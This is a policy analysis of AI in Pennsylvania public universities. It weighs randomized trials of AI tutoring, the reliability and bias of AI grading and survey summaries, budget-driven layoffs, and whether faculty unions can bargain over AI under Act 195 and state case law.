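In fall 2023, Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller, who teach physics at Harvard, compared an AI tutor with their own classroom teaching. They studied 194 students in an introductory course for life sciences majors. In consecutive weeks, each student took one lesson in class and another at home with the tutor. One group began in class and the other with the tutor. On short tests after the lesson, students averaged 4.4 with the tutor and 3.6 in class, according to Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). Both groups started from the same baseline, and students gained about twice as much with the tutor as in class.

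Kestin's class was a demanding comparison because his students work through problems with their peers while he gives feedback, instead of listening to traditional lectures. But he also gave the tutor a lot of help. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes how he gave the software, which ran on an OpenAI GPT model, the correct solutions and the feedback notes he had prepared for class. He told it to keep its messages short, reveal one step at a time and encourage students to try a problem before seeing the answer. The home sessions were held at set times and supervised over Zoom, so students could not simply skip them.

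*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a much less encouraging result from an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey, also in fall 2023. The researchers randomly assigned each class to practice math with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, a GPT-4 tutor designed to give hints, or only textbooks and notes. For each of four topics, teachers reviewed the material with the whole class, and students practiced for 90 minutes and then took an exam without AI.

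| Practice method | Practice score compared with no AI | Later exam score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

Students with the plain chatbot often just asked for the answer. They finished more problems but did less of the thinking that the exam tested. The chatbot solved the problems correctly only half the time, and its step-by-step method was wrong in 42% of cases, The Hechinger Report noted. The researchers gave the hint-giving tutor the correct solutions, which removed most of those errors.

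The tutors' design explains part of the difference between the two trials. Kestin's software withheld answers, as did the better of the two Turkish tools. But the Turkish students who used that tool learned no more than classmates who practiced alone, so withholding answers seems only to have prevented harm.

The rest probably comes from what each tutor replaced. The Harvard tutor replaced a class that moved at one speed for everyone, so students could set their own pace through new material. In Turkey, the tutor replaced time spent struggling with problems alone, which is already a good way to learn math. The students also differed in age and preparation, and Harvard undergraduates under supervision may be unusually willing to follow a tutor's hints. A general-purpose chatbot is closer to the tool that lowered exam scores in Turkey than to the Harvard tutor, so the Harvard result is weak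 evidence for giving one to everyone at a university.

### Trials that lasted a whole course

Two lessons are too few to show whether students will still use an AI tutor properly late in the term. Two larger trials followed university students through full courses and had opposite results.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) studied 55 classes with 7,200 students between spring 2025 and spring 2026. The universities included Carnegie Mellon, Pitt's neighbor in Pittsburgh, and the University of Pennsylvania. The classes covered applied, mostly quantitative subjects such as statistics, data analysis and forecasting. Instructors designed their own AI tools, and the researchers randomly assigned classes to use them immediately or wait at least a term. The tools included practice exams, tutors that asked guiding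 questions, and simulated business clients for students to interview.

The researchers measured learning with supervised, in-person exams, mostly on paper. They measured how each class's scores changed from its own earlier terms, then compared classes that had AI with classes still waiting for it. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely students' scores vary. That would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59 SD.

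This study is the best evidence that AI can improve a university course, but it has weaknesses. Many of the instructors also co-wrote the study, and they knew when their classes had AI. They had to choose their measures of learning before they learned which classes would have it, which reduces the risk of wishful grading but doesn't remove it. The researchers also made a sensible but unplanned decision to drop ten class-terms (one term of one class) because students could have used AI in the exams.

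The University of Maryland tried a more standardized tool in fall 2025. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the provost wanted a study before the university offered its AI assistant to all 40,000 students. The researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add it to their courses, which ranged from English to biology. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, and drew on course materials the instructor selected.

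Liu, Sweet and colleagues reported in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* that final grades were 0.37 standard deviations (SD) lower in sections with the AI tutor than in sections of the same course without it. A drop of that size would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Across all 2,379 students, grades were 0.29 SD lower with the tutor, but the statistical evidence was weaker. Recorded participation in online discussions, assignments and quizzes was 0.90 SD lower in the same-course comparison. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students as for others.

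But Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, pointed out that only about 15% of the students with access to the assistant ever opened it, and around 40% of those had a single session. If the assistant harmed only the students who opened it, a 0.29 SD loss across all students with access would mean an average loss of about 1.9 SD among users. That would move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%, which is hard to believe after one or two conversations with a chatbot.

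Bartanen, an education professor, concluded that many of the paper's main claims were unsupported or wrong. The assistant might have affected students who never opened it, for example if their instructors offered less help themselves. But with only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict graders could also have produced a sizable difference, especially because the study measured course grades rather than scores on a common exam. The Maryland result is weak evidence that AI tutoring lowers achievement, though it is good evidence that students may ignore a tool the university gives them.

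Instructors at Maryland could also switch the assistant from giving direct answers to guiding students toward them, but only two had it set to guide at the end of term. About 74% of students' requests asked for information, explanations or solutions, and 11% involved practice or preparing for a test. In the 19-university trial, most instructors required students to attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before they saw an answer. The instructors also had training, technical help and regular meetings where they could see what colleagues had built.

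A trial in Chile supports the idea that how students use the software matters more than whether they have it. For *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) built a ChatGPT assistant for an econometrics course with about 300 students in the second half of 2025. Before the midterm, he emailed randomly chosen students to encourage them to use it. More of them did, but their scores did not improve. Before the final, he emailed a new random selection of students advice on how to learn with the assistant, including prompts for practice questions and step-by-step reasoning. Those students scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the final and were 12 percentage points more likely to pass it. The gains came on questions that required written reasoning, with no detectable change on multiple choice.

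Smaller university studies have found no gain in scores. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* compared an AI tutor with conventional instruction in an introductory marketing course and found no significant difference in performance. In UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn’t. Their Exam Scores Were the Same*, a professor encouraged AI use in one of two back-to-back economics sections. Students in that section became more engaged and confident but did no better on exams. The AI section had only 29 students, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect.

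### AI tutors against human tutors

AI does well in one-to-one tutoring, the subject of the trials that most directly compare it with a person. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors, human tutors on live video calls and no tutoring for students preparing for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. Both kinds of tutor saw the student's mistakes on a first test but not the questions on the final one. The researchers added new AI tutors as they became available, so this evidence is more current than the Harvard trial's.

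The researchers found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. To call them equivalent, they required the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap between AI and human tutors to fall within 4.09 percentage points either way. This is a stricter test than failing to find a difference, which can happen just because a study is small. They could therefore rule out a large difference, but not a small one in either direction.

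*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 students at five British secondary schools. An AI model designed for teaching drafted math tutoring messages, and expert tutors checked every draft before it reached a student. On every measure of learning, these students did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors working without AI. The result applies to AI and a tutor working together, because the tutors could rewrite anything they disliked. Google made the model and Eedi runs the tutoring platform, so both had an interest in a good result.

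Students left to themselves may not use an AI tutor enough to benefit. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports on a two-year school trial of Khanmigo, the AI tutor from the education nonprofit Khan Academy. Although 96% of students tried it, the median student sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Students' gains were similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI. A human tutor can interrupt when a student makes an error, and a professor can ask why someone has stopped coming to class. Software could do some of this too, but students can ignore a chatbot more easily than a person.

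### How accurate average grades can hide wrong ones

A university deciding whether to trust AI grading would want to know whether it agrees with human graders, gives the same essay the same mark twice, treats groups of students equally and writes useful comments. Vendors could truthfully advertise high average agreement with human graders even if many students got the wrong grade.

Suppose a professor marks 120 essays, four at each score from 60 to 89, and letter grades change at 60, 70, 80 and 90. Software marks the same essays. It gives the same score as the professor on 60 of them, misses by three points on 40 and by eight points on 20. Half of the errors of each size are too high and half are too low, and they are spread evenly across the range of scores.

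| Size of error | Essays | Essays with a different letter grade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0 |
| 3 points | 40 | 12 |
| 8 points | 20 | 16 |
| Total | 120 | 28 |

The software gives 28 students, or 23% of the class, a different letter grade from the professor's, and 14 of them get a lower one. A three-point error changes the letter for only the 30% of essays close enough to a grade boundary, but an eight-point error changes it for 80%. The software still looks excellent on the usual summary figures, with a class average identical to the professor's, an average error of 2.3 points and a correlation of about 0.92 between the two sets of marks.

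The same figures can also hide bias. If 40 of the 120 students write in English as a second language and all 30 downward errors are in their marks, those marks would be 3.5 points too low on average, while everyone else's would be 1.75 points too high. The class average and the average error would not change. To find the problem, the university would have to know which students belong to each group and compare errors between the groups.

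Marking the same essays several times would show whether the errors are random. Chatbots choose their words partly by chance and can give the same essay different marks on different runs. If the eight-point errors affect different students each time, the university can reduce them by averaging several runs. Averaging will not remove a consistent bias against a certain style of writing.

Two experienced professors would also disagree on some of these essays, so a fair test needs a second professor to grade them independently. If the second professor's letter grades differed from the first's on 30 essays and the software's differed on 28, the case against the software would have to rest on something other than accuracy, such as a student's ability to ask the grader for an explanation.

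It is unclear how well current models would grade the essays, lab reports and exams that Pitt and State System students hand in. GPT-4's errors on school math in 2023 are weak evidence, because newer models make far fewer of them. But a model that gets the right answer itself can still give a half-finished argument too much or too little credit.

The British tutoring trial offers some evidence on the quality of comments. The supervising tutors approved 76.4% of the drafted messages after changing at most two characters, and they edited the rest more heavily or did not approve them. The messages were replies in a math chat, where a tutor can correct a misunderstanding a minute later, while a professor who returns comments on a final paper may never have the chance to do so.

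AI can also make more frequent testing practical. *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (Lu and Shi, 2026) describes a 13-week computing theory course at a Hong Kong university's campus in Guangzhou. The course replaced lectures with AI-assisted study and frequent closed-book tests, which AI agents helped the instructor write and mark. The evidence is weekly scores, a survey of 18 students and the project's record of edits, with no control group. It shows that one instructor could run such a system with AI's help, but not that the marks were accurate.

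### Judging professors from student surveys

AI is already good at sorting student comments by topic. In the 19-university trial, Li and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model, label 1,414 comments on what students liked about the AI tools, using seven themes such as exam practice and saving time. A human researcher labeled a random 200 of them and agreed with the model on 95.9% of the labeling decisions.

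That figure can mislead, as an average grade can. Seven yes-or-no decisions on each of 200 comments make 1,400 decisions, so a 4.1% disagreement rate means about 57 disagreements. If each disagreement fell on a different comment, more than a quarter of the comments would have a disputed label. Two people applying the themes at random, as often as the model did, would also agree on about 75% of decisions, because most themes don't apply to most comments.

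Statisticians correct for chance agreement with Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here it is about (0.959 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75), or 0.84, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. This is strong agreement, good enough for a research team that wants to know what hundreds of students valued. A department chair evaluating one untenured professor from 25 comments has less room for error and could read them all in a few minutes.

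A more serious problem is that the surveys themselves can fail to reflect gains in learning. In the 19-university trial, exam scores rose but ratings in the universities' own course evaluations did not. The estimated change in ratings was slightly negative and could have been due to chance. Even a perfectly accurate AI summary of those evaluations would not have shown the improvement.

Students can also overestimate how much they have learned. In the Turkish trial, students who had used the plain chatbot did not think it had made them learn less, although their exam scores were lower. Those with the hint-giving tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam, but they had not. Their teachers would have looked better in a survey than the exam results justified.

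A summary also repeats any bias in the students' answers. Suppose two professors teach equally well, each to a class of 30, and would get identical ratings on a five-point scale, except that six students take two points off one professor because of her accent. Her average falls by 0.4. A colleague reading the original comments might notice that the complaints were about her accent, but software that accurately reports that students found her "less clear" would repeat the bias and make it harder to see.

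An AI summary of a student survey also leaves out the views of students who didn't respond. Of the 4,898 students the researchers invited to take a separate survey about the AI tools, 2,019 responded, or 41%. A summary of their answers can't show what the other 59% thought, and readers won't know how many students are missing unless it states the response rate. Pitt's current limits on using student surveys to judge teaching would address part of this problem if they also covered summaries of the surveys written by software.

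Software could instead evaluate professors from grades or activity on a course website, but it might penalize them for a tool their university had chosen. In the Maryland trial, students whose professors were randomly given an AI assistant got lower grades and participated much less online, so an automatic score based on those records would have marked those professors down. In the 19-university trial, students learned more, but measures of engagement such as attendance and website activity did not detectably change.

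It is unclear how accurately current AI can score a recorded lecture or class discussion. A natural test would be whether its scores agree with a trained observer's, but as with grades, agreement would not be enough. A dean would also need to know how often the software misjudges an individual professor, and whether it misjudges those with an unusual teaching style more often.

### Could AI replace the instructor?

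These trials don't show whether AI could take over a whole course, because people kept doing important parts of the work.

| Trial | AI used | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard | A GPT model, 2023 | Wrote the lessons, supplied the solutions and supervised the sessions |
| Bastani and colleagues | GPT-4, 2023 | Taught the material before students practiced |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o, 2025 | Taught the courses and chose the tutor's materials |
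| Li and colleagues | Different tools in each class, 2025–26 | Taught the courses and designed the AI tools |
| Gallegos | A ChatGPT assistant, 2025 | Gave lectures and ran teaching assistant sessions |

Newer models would probably make fewer factual errors than the ones in these trials and depend less on an answer key. A stronger model might have helped one instructor in the 19-university trial, who never released the planned tools because their answers were not accurate enough and there was no time to fix them.

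Better models may do less for the other problems. A chatbot that solves every homework problem correctly is more tempting to copy from than one that is wrong half the time, so it could weaken learning further if students use it the same way. A stronger model also doesn't help students who don't use it. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* pooled earlier studies and found no significant difference in learning between model versions, even though GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on tests of reasoning. That finding may no longer hold, because the gap between GPT-4 and the best models of late 2026 is much larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

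The evidence comes closer to supporting AI as a replacement for individual help than for running a course. *StudentBench* suggests that AI can match a human tutor when the student shows up and the goal is a test score. Some instructors in the 19-university trial said students now used human help less, and one reported fewer emails about logistics and fewer visits to office hours. At Pitt, graduate assistants may do much of that work. The comparison with human tutors did not include the professor's other duties, such as deciding what a course should cover and whether a student has earned credit.

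A direct test would randomly assign sections of the same course to a professor or to AI alone, give everyone the same supervised exam, and count the students who dropped out, because a course can raise its average score by losing struggling students. Maestro University, a for-profit college, used a chatbot in place of instructors without that kind of evidence. New America's *The AI College* (2026) reported widespread frustration among its students and possible violations of the law. This is a warning about one college's choices, but without a comparison group it can't show how much of the trouble came from the AI and how much from the way the college was run.

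## Why seek limits in a contract instead of university policy?

Maestro used a chatbot as the instructor before anyone had shown that it could do the job. An employer that wants to save money may not wait for proof, so the unions' case for a contract doesn't depend on AI teaching well. The unions argue that AI could reduce the need for instructors and that administrators under budget pressure may use it that way. They also argue that administrators can change university policy without the faculty's consent, whereas a union can enforce a contract. The budget pressure is real, at least at the State System, and administrators do control most policy. There is much less evidence that any professor has lost a job to AI.

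### Could AI reduce the need for instructors?

AFT's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a web page on AI in higher education, calls the promise of fully autonomous services "a generational threat to campus labor". That is a forecast. Recent job cuts at Pennsylvania universities had other reported causes:

| Institution | Cut | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth University (State System) | 75 faculty and 100 staff jobs, planned by June 30, 2027 | A $17 million budget gap |
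| PennWest University (State System) | 13 union employees furloughed in fall 2025 | Falling enrollment |
| Temple University | 236 positions, mostly through voluntary retirements and resignations | A structural deficit |
| Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute | 10% of staff | Reliance on federal funding |

The Commonwealth figures come from The Express' *Osgood* (2026), and PennWest's come from TribLive. American School & University's *Temple approves FY2027 budget with tuition increase and job cuts* covers Temple, and Franklin (2026) covers Carnegie Mellon in *Timeline*.

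AI could still contribute to a cut even if the announcement doesn't mention it. Suppose ten instructors in a department each work 40 hours a week, including 10 hours of grading. If software halves the grading, the department saves 50 hours a week, which is more than one full-time job. The dean could let the instructors spend that time with students, or could leave the next vacancy unfilled even if nobody believed that AI could teach a course.

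The Cook County College Teachers Union's *Facing the AI Future* describes a more direct route, in which a dean uploads old syllabi to an AI tool and presents the resulting online course as a cheaper alternative to part-time instructors. The guide gives this as an example but doesn't name a college that did it.

AI may also make more work for instructors. Elon News Network (2026) reported that in a fall 2025 survey of more than 1,000 faculty nationwide, 86% thought AI was likely to affect their work and 78% said it had increased cheating. Lee Rainie of Elon University, which helped run the survey, attributed much of the expected change to cheating, so the 86% is a poor measure of how many professors fear for their jobs. Elon University's *Elon/AAC&U national survey* (2026) describes the survey as non-scientific. If professors respond to cheating with oral exams and supervised drafts, universities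 could need more of their time.

### Budget pressure at the State System and Pitt

The State System has lost about a third of its enrollment since 2010, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Enrollment rose 0.6% to about 83,000 in fall 2025, which PASSHE (2025) called the first systemwide increase in more than a decade, and was almost 83,000 again in fall 2026. But the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Western Pa.'s state-owned universities report stable enrollment as a projected cliff looms* (2026) reported that the universities expect fewer students for years to come.

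Commonwealth University, which has campuses in Bloomsburg, Lock Haven and Mansfield, is under the most visible financial pressure. It has not balanced its budget since the State System formed it in 2022. The State System recently gave it $38 million to pay off debts and told it to break even by June 30, 2027. Its president, Jeff Osgood, told employees on September 14 that relying on retirements and other departures was no longer realistic.

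The planned savings are about $97,000 for each of the 175 jobs. At the price Cal State pays for ChatGPT, roughly $24 a year per eligible person, the savings from one job would cover accounts for about 4,000 people for a year. The software's cost would hardly stop a university in this position from trying to save labor with it. But the university would save money only if the software did enough of the work, or if the remaining employees took on the rest.

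Osgood said the people who kept their jobs would have to take on more work or teach new classes. The university also planned to examine new ways to offer classes, which could mean larger sections or more online courses as easily as AI. Chancellor Fiorentino, discussing which programs the campuses offer, said he had already challenged them to "deliver programs more efficiently". He made the remark in a TribLive interview that the Mon Valley Independent's *PennWest lagging behind IUP, Slippery Rock in enrollment gains* (2026) also quoted. These remarks show a motive to save on teaching, but not a plan to use AI to do it.

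Budget pressure can also lead universities to cut back on AI. Sacramento State eliminated its chief AI officer's position during a wave of layoffs, according to Sidorkin, who held it.

Pitt has less reason to cut teachers. *A Message from Chancellor Gabel* reported a balanced budget for the 2027 fiscal year, growing enrollment and a financial situation that "remains solid". Its financial trouble has been mostly in research. In July 2025 Pitt ended a four-month hiring freeze and began a "controlled hiring process", according to The Bradford Era's *Pitt raises tuition, ends hiring freeze for upcoming school year* (2025). More federal research cuts followed in the first half of 2026. If Pitt does use AI to save on teaching, it will most likely do so by enrolling more students without hiring more instructors, which a promise against layoffs would not prevent.

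Unions can reasonably ask why an administration with no plan to replace faculty would refuse to say so in a contract. At Miami University in Ohio, the faculty union, FAM, proposed that management agree not to replace or evaluate faculty and librarians with generative AI. The university rejected the language twice, according to the union's appeal for support, *AI Protections are Crucial for Student Learning*. The university may be planning to cut jobs, or it may not want to give up options or let an arbitrator decide what counts as replacement.

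### Who controls university policy?

Pitt's current policy already gives professors much of what a union might want, including "full authority" over AI in their courses. But the provost and the chief information officer made that promise in an announcement, and the administration could withdraw it in another. Professors could protest, perhaps successfully, but they could take the change to an arbitrator only if it broke the contract.

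The best-known evidence on who makes these decisions is a survey in the AAUP's *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions* (2025). In December 2024, the AAUP invited 5,000 randomly chosen members to take it online, and about 500 did so within two weeks. Of those, 71% said administrations "overwhelmingly led" decision-making and AI initiatives. Many also said they had little meaningful input, though the report gives no percentage.

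About 90% of the 5,000 people invited to take the survey did not answer, so the 71% represents roughly 355 people. A random sample of 500 would normally put that figure within about four percentage points of the true one for all members, but only if the people who answered were typical. Members angry about AI may have been more likely to respond, and AAUP members may already be more skeptical of administrators than other professors are. The AAUP cautions that the results don't necessarily represent its membership or academic workers in general.

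The report also gives two different figures, 76% and 38%, for the share of respondents who said AI had worsened job enthusiasm, perhaps because it used different definitions of "worse".

The survey supports the claim that administrators usually lead on AI. It doesn't measure how often they reverse policies that faculty rely on, which is the danger a contract would guard against. Only 15% of respondents said their institution required them to use AI, so administrators were mostly promoting it without making it compulsory. Respondents also answered about ten months before Pitt's agreement with Anthropic.

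The central office of California's community college system authorized generative AI tools for every college. This "effectively circumvented" the process by which individual districts normally consult faculty about technology, according to *Who Protects Faculty?*, an article from FACCC, a faculty association for those colleges. A faculty senate with a good local procedure may have little influence if someone above the campus has already made the decision.

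An administration that can change a policy on its own can also correct a bad one quickly. If Pitt adopted an AI rule that was too strict, the provost could relax it before the next semester. Pitt would need the union's agreement to relax a contract clause, and the union might want something in return.

### What can a contract enforce?

Commonwealth's layoffs are now testing how much a contract protects professors. Under the faculty agreement, Osgood said, the university must lay off its newest hires first and cannot single out one campus for cuts. The staff unions' contracts don't prevent it from targeting a campus, so the university could cut staff more deeply at one campus than at the others.

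The contract also requires the university to warn tenured faculty by October 30 if they could lose their jobs at the end of the academic year. Other ranks have different deadlines, the latest in March. In late October the university notified 108 faculty, though it had said it would cut 75 positions. In a November 5 press release, APSCUF argued that the contract requires notice to specific people, and that the university had instead frightened many who were not going to lose their jobs. The union said it would file an unfair-labor-practice charge, a complaint that an employer has violated labor law.

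So many people may have been warned partly because of the deadline. An employer that must give notice before it has decided whom to lay off has a reason to warn more people than it will lay off.

The contract regulates the order and timing of layoffs and gives APSCUF grounds to challenge how the university applied those rules, but it has not stopped the layoffs. *Union reps from Commonwealth U campuses speak out against retrenchment* (The Express, 2026) reports that representatives of several unions went to the state Capitol in October to ask lawmakers to prevent the faculty cuts. Their appeal suggests that they could not prevent the cuts through arbitration.

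An AI clause could be harder to enforce than a seniority rule. Anyone with a list of hiring dates can check whether the newest professors were laid off first, but it is much harder to show that a dean left a job vacant because of AI, especially when enrollment is also falling. After her union won protection against AI layoffs, Leah VanDassor, a union leader in the St. Paul, Minnesota, schools, acknowledged that the district could still use AI instead of replacing someone who retired, according to AFT's *Bargaining for the future*.

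Another problem is that software could grade a whole semester's essays before a grievance reached an arbitrator. Requiring the university to notify the union before using a new system would help, because the union could object before work shifted from faculty to software.

### The administrations' case for flexibility

One strong objection Pitt and the State System could raise to an AI clause is that the technology changes faster than contracts do. If a four-year contract like APSCUF's had been signed in early December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, it would be expiring now. Its negotiators could hardly have written a sensible rule about which grading tools to allow.

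They could, however, have required a human instructor to be responsible for every grade, and that rule would still make sense. Clauses about responsibility and staffing should stay relevant longer than clauses about particular products. But if AI grading becomes more accurate and consistent than human grading, requiring people to do the grading could eventually harm students.

Union negotiators want to act early because AI is changing quickly. Kevin Wehr, who leads bargaining for the California Faculty Association, told CalMatters he worried about "closing the barn door after the horse has already gotten out". His union also backed a bill, which was nearing the governor's desk in summer 2026, to bar Cal State from replacing faculty with generative AI. With a law, the union would not have to trade pay for AI protections in bargaining, but a law would be even harder to revise than a contract.

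A joint union-management committee is a common compromise. It can bring in outside experts and revisit the rules without reopening the whole contract. But AAUP's *Examples of Memoranda of Understanding* (2026) warns that such an arrangement can lead a union to give up its right to bargain over new technology. A union would want the agreement to state that joining the committee does not waive any of its rights.

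Administrators also need room to balance a budget. Gabel wrote that Pitt must continue "maintaining flexibility" even though its finances are sound, and Pitt's 2025 hiring freeze shows how quickly a university may want to act. Protecting one group's jobs can also shift cuts to others. Commonwealth's options for avoiding layoffs included reducing scholarships, so a firmer guarantee for professors could leave students paying more. Staff would also be exposed to cuts because their contracts protect them less.

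This argument is serious at Commonwealth, which has to find the money somewhere. It is weaker at Pitt, which has a balanced budget and would be giving up a possible future saving.

A chatbot may help students when no teaching assistant is available, such as at one in the morning, and AI tutoring has matched human tutoring in some short sessions. A contract clause barring AI from any work that bargaining-unit members do might block this help, because answering students' questions is part of their jobs. The union could allow AI tutoring but insist that the university not use it to cut teaching assistants' positions or hours.

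The case is harder to settle for counseling. Sidorkin stands by his advice on using AI when no counselor is available, while his union took up the issue because the university could try to outsource counselors' work. Mash, APSCUF's president, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Pennsylvania's state-owned universities lack the student support they should have. He also cited technology needs, so his union doesn't oppose all spending on technology.

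Finally, administrators can argue that teaching decisions belong in shared governance, the senates and committees through which faculty help make academic decisions. The AAUP's own 1966 principles give faculty primary responsibility for the curriculum and teaching methods. A senate can consider how the needs of chemistry and writing courses differ, while an arbitrator has to apply the contract's wording. Pitt's faculty contract also excludes the School of Medicine, so a rule in it wouldn't protect professors there.

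Faculty bodies can often only advise. The AAUP recommends a much stronger body, an elected committee that could challenge technology purchases and have the university cancel a harmful product. A sensible division would leave teaching methods to faculty committees and put job security, workload and performance evaluation in the contract. Some questions, such as whether a department uses AI grading, would still fall under both.

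### Faculty who want to use AI

Faculty disagree about how much to restrict AI, and the unions have to represent all of them. Oberle, the Sacramento State professor, said his union was trying to accommodate both people "deeply opposed to AI's very existence" and people excited about it. Sidorkin, a member of the same union, told CalMatters he was "disappointed" in the union for filing charges over campus chatbots. In the AAUP survey, a quarter of respondents said they used AI for service, administrative and teaching tasks, such as drafting emails and recommendation letters.

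AFT's *Key Principles for Using Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the union published in September of that year, tries to protect both groups. It holds that "any AI usage must start and end with a human decision-maker". It also calls for the following:

- Unions and shared governance bodies should have a binding role in campus AI policy.
- Employers should negotiate over AI that affects workload, intellectual property or evaluation, and unions should be able to bargain over its effects even where the law does not require bargaining over the decision to use it.
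- AI should not increase workloads without more pay or an adjustment to the work.
- Faculty should decide "if, when and how" to use AI in their own teaching and research.

The last principle can conflict with the first two. If a union and a university agree to ban AI grading, a professor who wants to use it loses a choice that the AFT says belongs to the individual. Bargaining also takes time, and FACCC's article acknowledges that when a union demands to negotiate over a new tool's effects, faculty who want the tool have to wait until the talks end.

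A contract can reduce this conflict by limiting what the employer may require or use to justify a staffing cut, while letting professors choose their own tools. It can't remove the conflict entirely, because a professor who chooses to use grading software can still take work away from a graduate assistant.

The USW's general position allows this kind of compromise. Kim Miller, an assistant to the union's international president, told PublicSource that the key was to balance encouraging employers to adopt new technology with protecting workers' safety and job security. She also recommended retraining workers and using collective bargaining to keep their jobs. She was speaking about workplaces in general, including the factories where the union has dealt with automation for decades, so her remarks don't show what the USW has proposed at Pitt.

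Miller said that ideally the union works with the employer "well before any technology is implemented". Chatbots are already in use at Pitt, but the union can still bargain over required AI grading and AI performance evaluation before either becomes routine.

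## Must a Pennsylvania public university bargain over AI?

The unions at Pitt and the State System can propose any AI clause, but state law requires the universities to bargain over only some subjects. A public employer can decide on "utilization of technology" without bargaining, but it must bargain before giving union members' work to outsiders. AI that teaches or grades could fall under either rule, and no known Pennsylvania ruling settles which one applies.

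### What Act 195 requires

Pennsylvania's Public Employe Relations Act of 1970 (the spelling is the act's own), usually called Act 195, governs bargaining at both employers. The General Assembly passed it to give public workers the right to organize. It covers state agencies and also educational institutions that receive public money, unless federal labor law covers them.

Section 701 requires the employer and the union to meet at reasonable times and negotiate in good faith over "wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment", which are the mandatory subjects of bargaining. Neither side has to accept a proposal or make a concession, so a university could bargain over AI for months and still refuse every limit on its use.

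Section 702 exempts "matters of inherent managerial policy" from bargaining, including the employer's functions and programs, standards of service, overall budget, use of technology, organizational structure, and selection and direction of personnel. If a policy affects pay, hours or working conditions, the employer must still "meet and discuss" it when the union asks. The employer hears the union's recommendations and then makes the final decision.

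Section 703 bars contract terms that conflict with a state statute. For example, if legislators required public universities to use a particular AI system, a union contract could not forbid that use.

| Subject | What the university must do | Can a contract cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wages, hours and working conditions | Bargain in good faith | Yes |
| Managerial policy | Meet and discuss if asked, then decide | Yes, if the university agrees |
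| A term that conflicts with a statute | Keep it out of effect | No |

### Weighing employees' interests against policy

Most decisions about AI at work would affect both employees and policy. The state Supreme Court set the test for such cases in 1975 in *Pennsylvania Labor Relations Board v. State College Area School District*, which began with a complaint by a teachers' union. A subject of fundamental concern to employees stays open to bargaining even if it touches on basic policy. The state labor board, and then the courts, must decide whether its impact on pay, hours and working conditions outweighs its probable effect on "the basic policy of the system as a whole". In doing so, they must put the public interest first.

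Technology is therefore not automatically exempt, even though section 702 names it. But unions can find the test hard to meet, as APSCUF did in 2020. The State System had adopted a policy requiring all employees to undergo criminal background checks and report serious arrests. After the legislature exempted many faculty from similar requirements in state law, APSCUF asked to bargain over whether the policy should still apply to them, but the State System refused.

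Justice Todd (2020), in *Association of Pennsylvania State College and University Faculties v. Pennsylvania Labor Relations Board*, agreed with the union that the policy affected fundamental interests, because a disclosure could lead to discipline or dismissal. But the court held that the State System did not have to bargain, because its interest in protecting minors on campus outweighed those interests. The court also rejected a test more favorable to employees, which a lower court had borrowed from police and fire cases. Even that lower court, which had sided with the union, had listed technology among naturally managerial topics.

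The ruling is less helpful to the universities on AI than it first appears. Children's safety is about as strong a public interest as an employer can claim, and cheaper grading is a much weaker one. A footnote also limits the decision. The policy only gathered information, and the State System conceded that any resulting discipline would require just cause under the contract. Todd added that confidentiality, access to the records and how long the universities kept them might be subject to impact bargaining, which covers a policy's effects on employees but not the policy itself.

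METRO Magazine, a transit trade publication, describes the same division in labor law on automation generally, where an employer may be free to automate but still have to bargain over the effects. In a Chicago dispute, the city's transit agency cut 24 union positions when it introduced smart-card fares, according to the National Law Review. The affected workers stayed employed but lost pay and seniority rights, and their schedules and work locations changed. Impact bargaining could soften losses like these without bringing back the old fare system.

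### Giving union members' work to others

Unions have done better when an employer kept a service going but moved the work out of the bargaining unit. In 1972, the Mars Area School District, north of Pittsburgh, dismissed eleven paid teacher aides and relied on unpaid volunteers, who did many of the same tasks, including tutoring and correcting tests. Justice Roberts (1978), in *Pennsylvania Labor Relations Board v. Mars Area School District*, held that the district should have bargained first. The district had changed "only the cost of attaining" its educational goals, not the goals themselves.

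Justice Pomeroy dissented in part. He pointed out that volunteers had worked in the schools for years, and that teachers had taken back some of the aides' tasks. But he agreed that the district had a duty to bargain, partly because the cut saved only $25,000, less than 1% of its budget.

Judge Craig (1989), in *Midland Bor. Sch. D. v. Labor Rel. Bd*, applied the same principle to teaching. Midland, a steel town northwest of Pittsburgh, had lost its main employer, and its school district was badly in debt. The district paid a neighboring district to educate all its students in grades 7 through 12 for five years and furloughed thirteen teachers. The Commonwealth Court agreed with the labor board that the district had contracted out union work, mainly to save money. The board had said that an employer could, by contrast, permanently end a service such as student transportation without bargaining.

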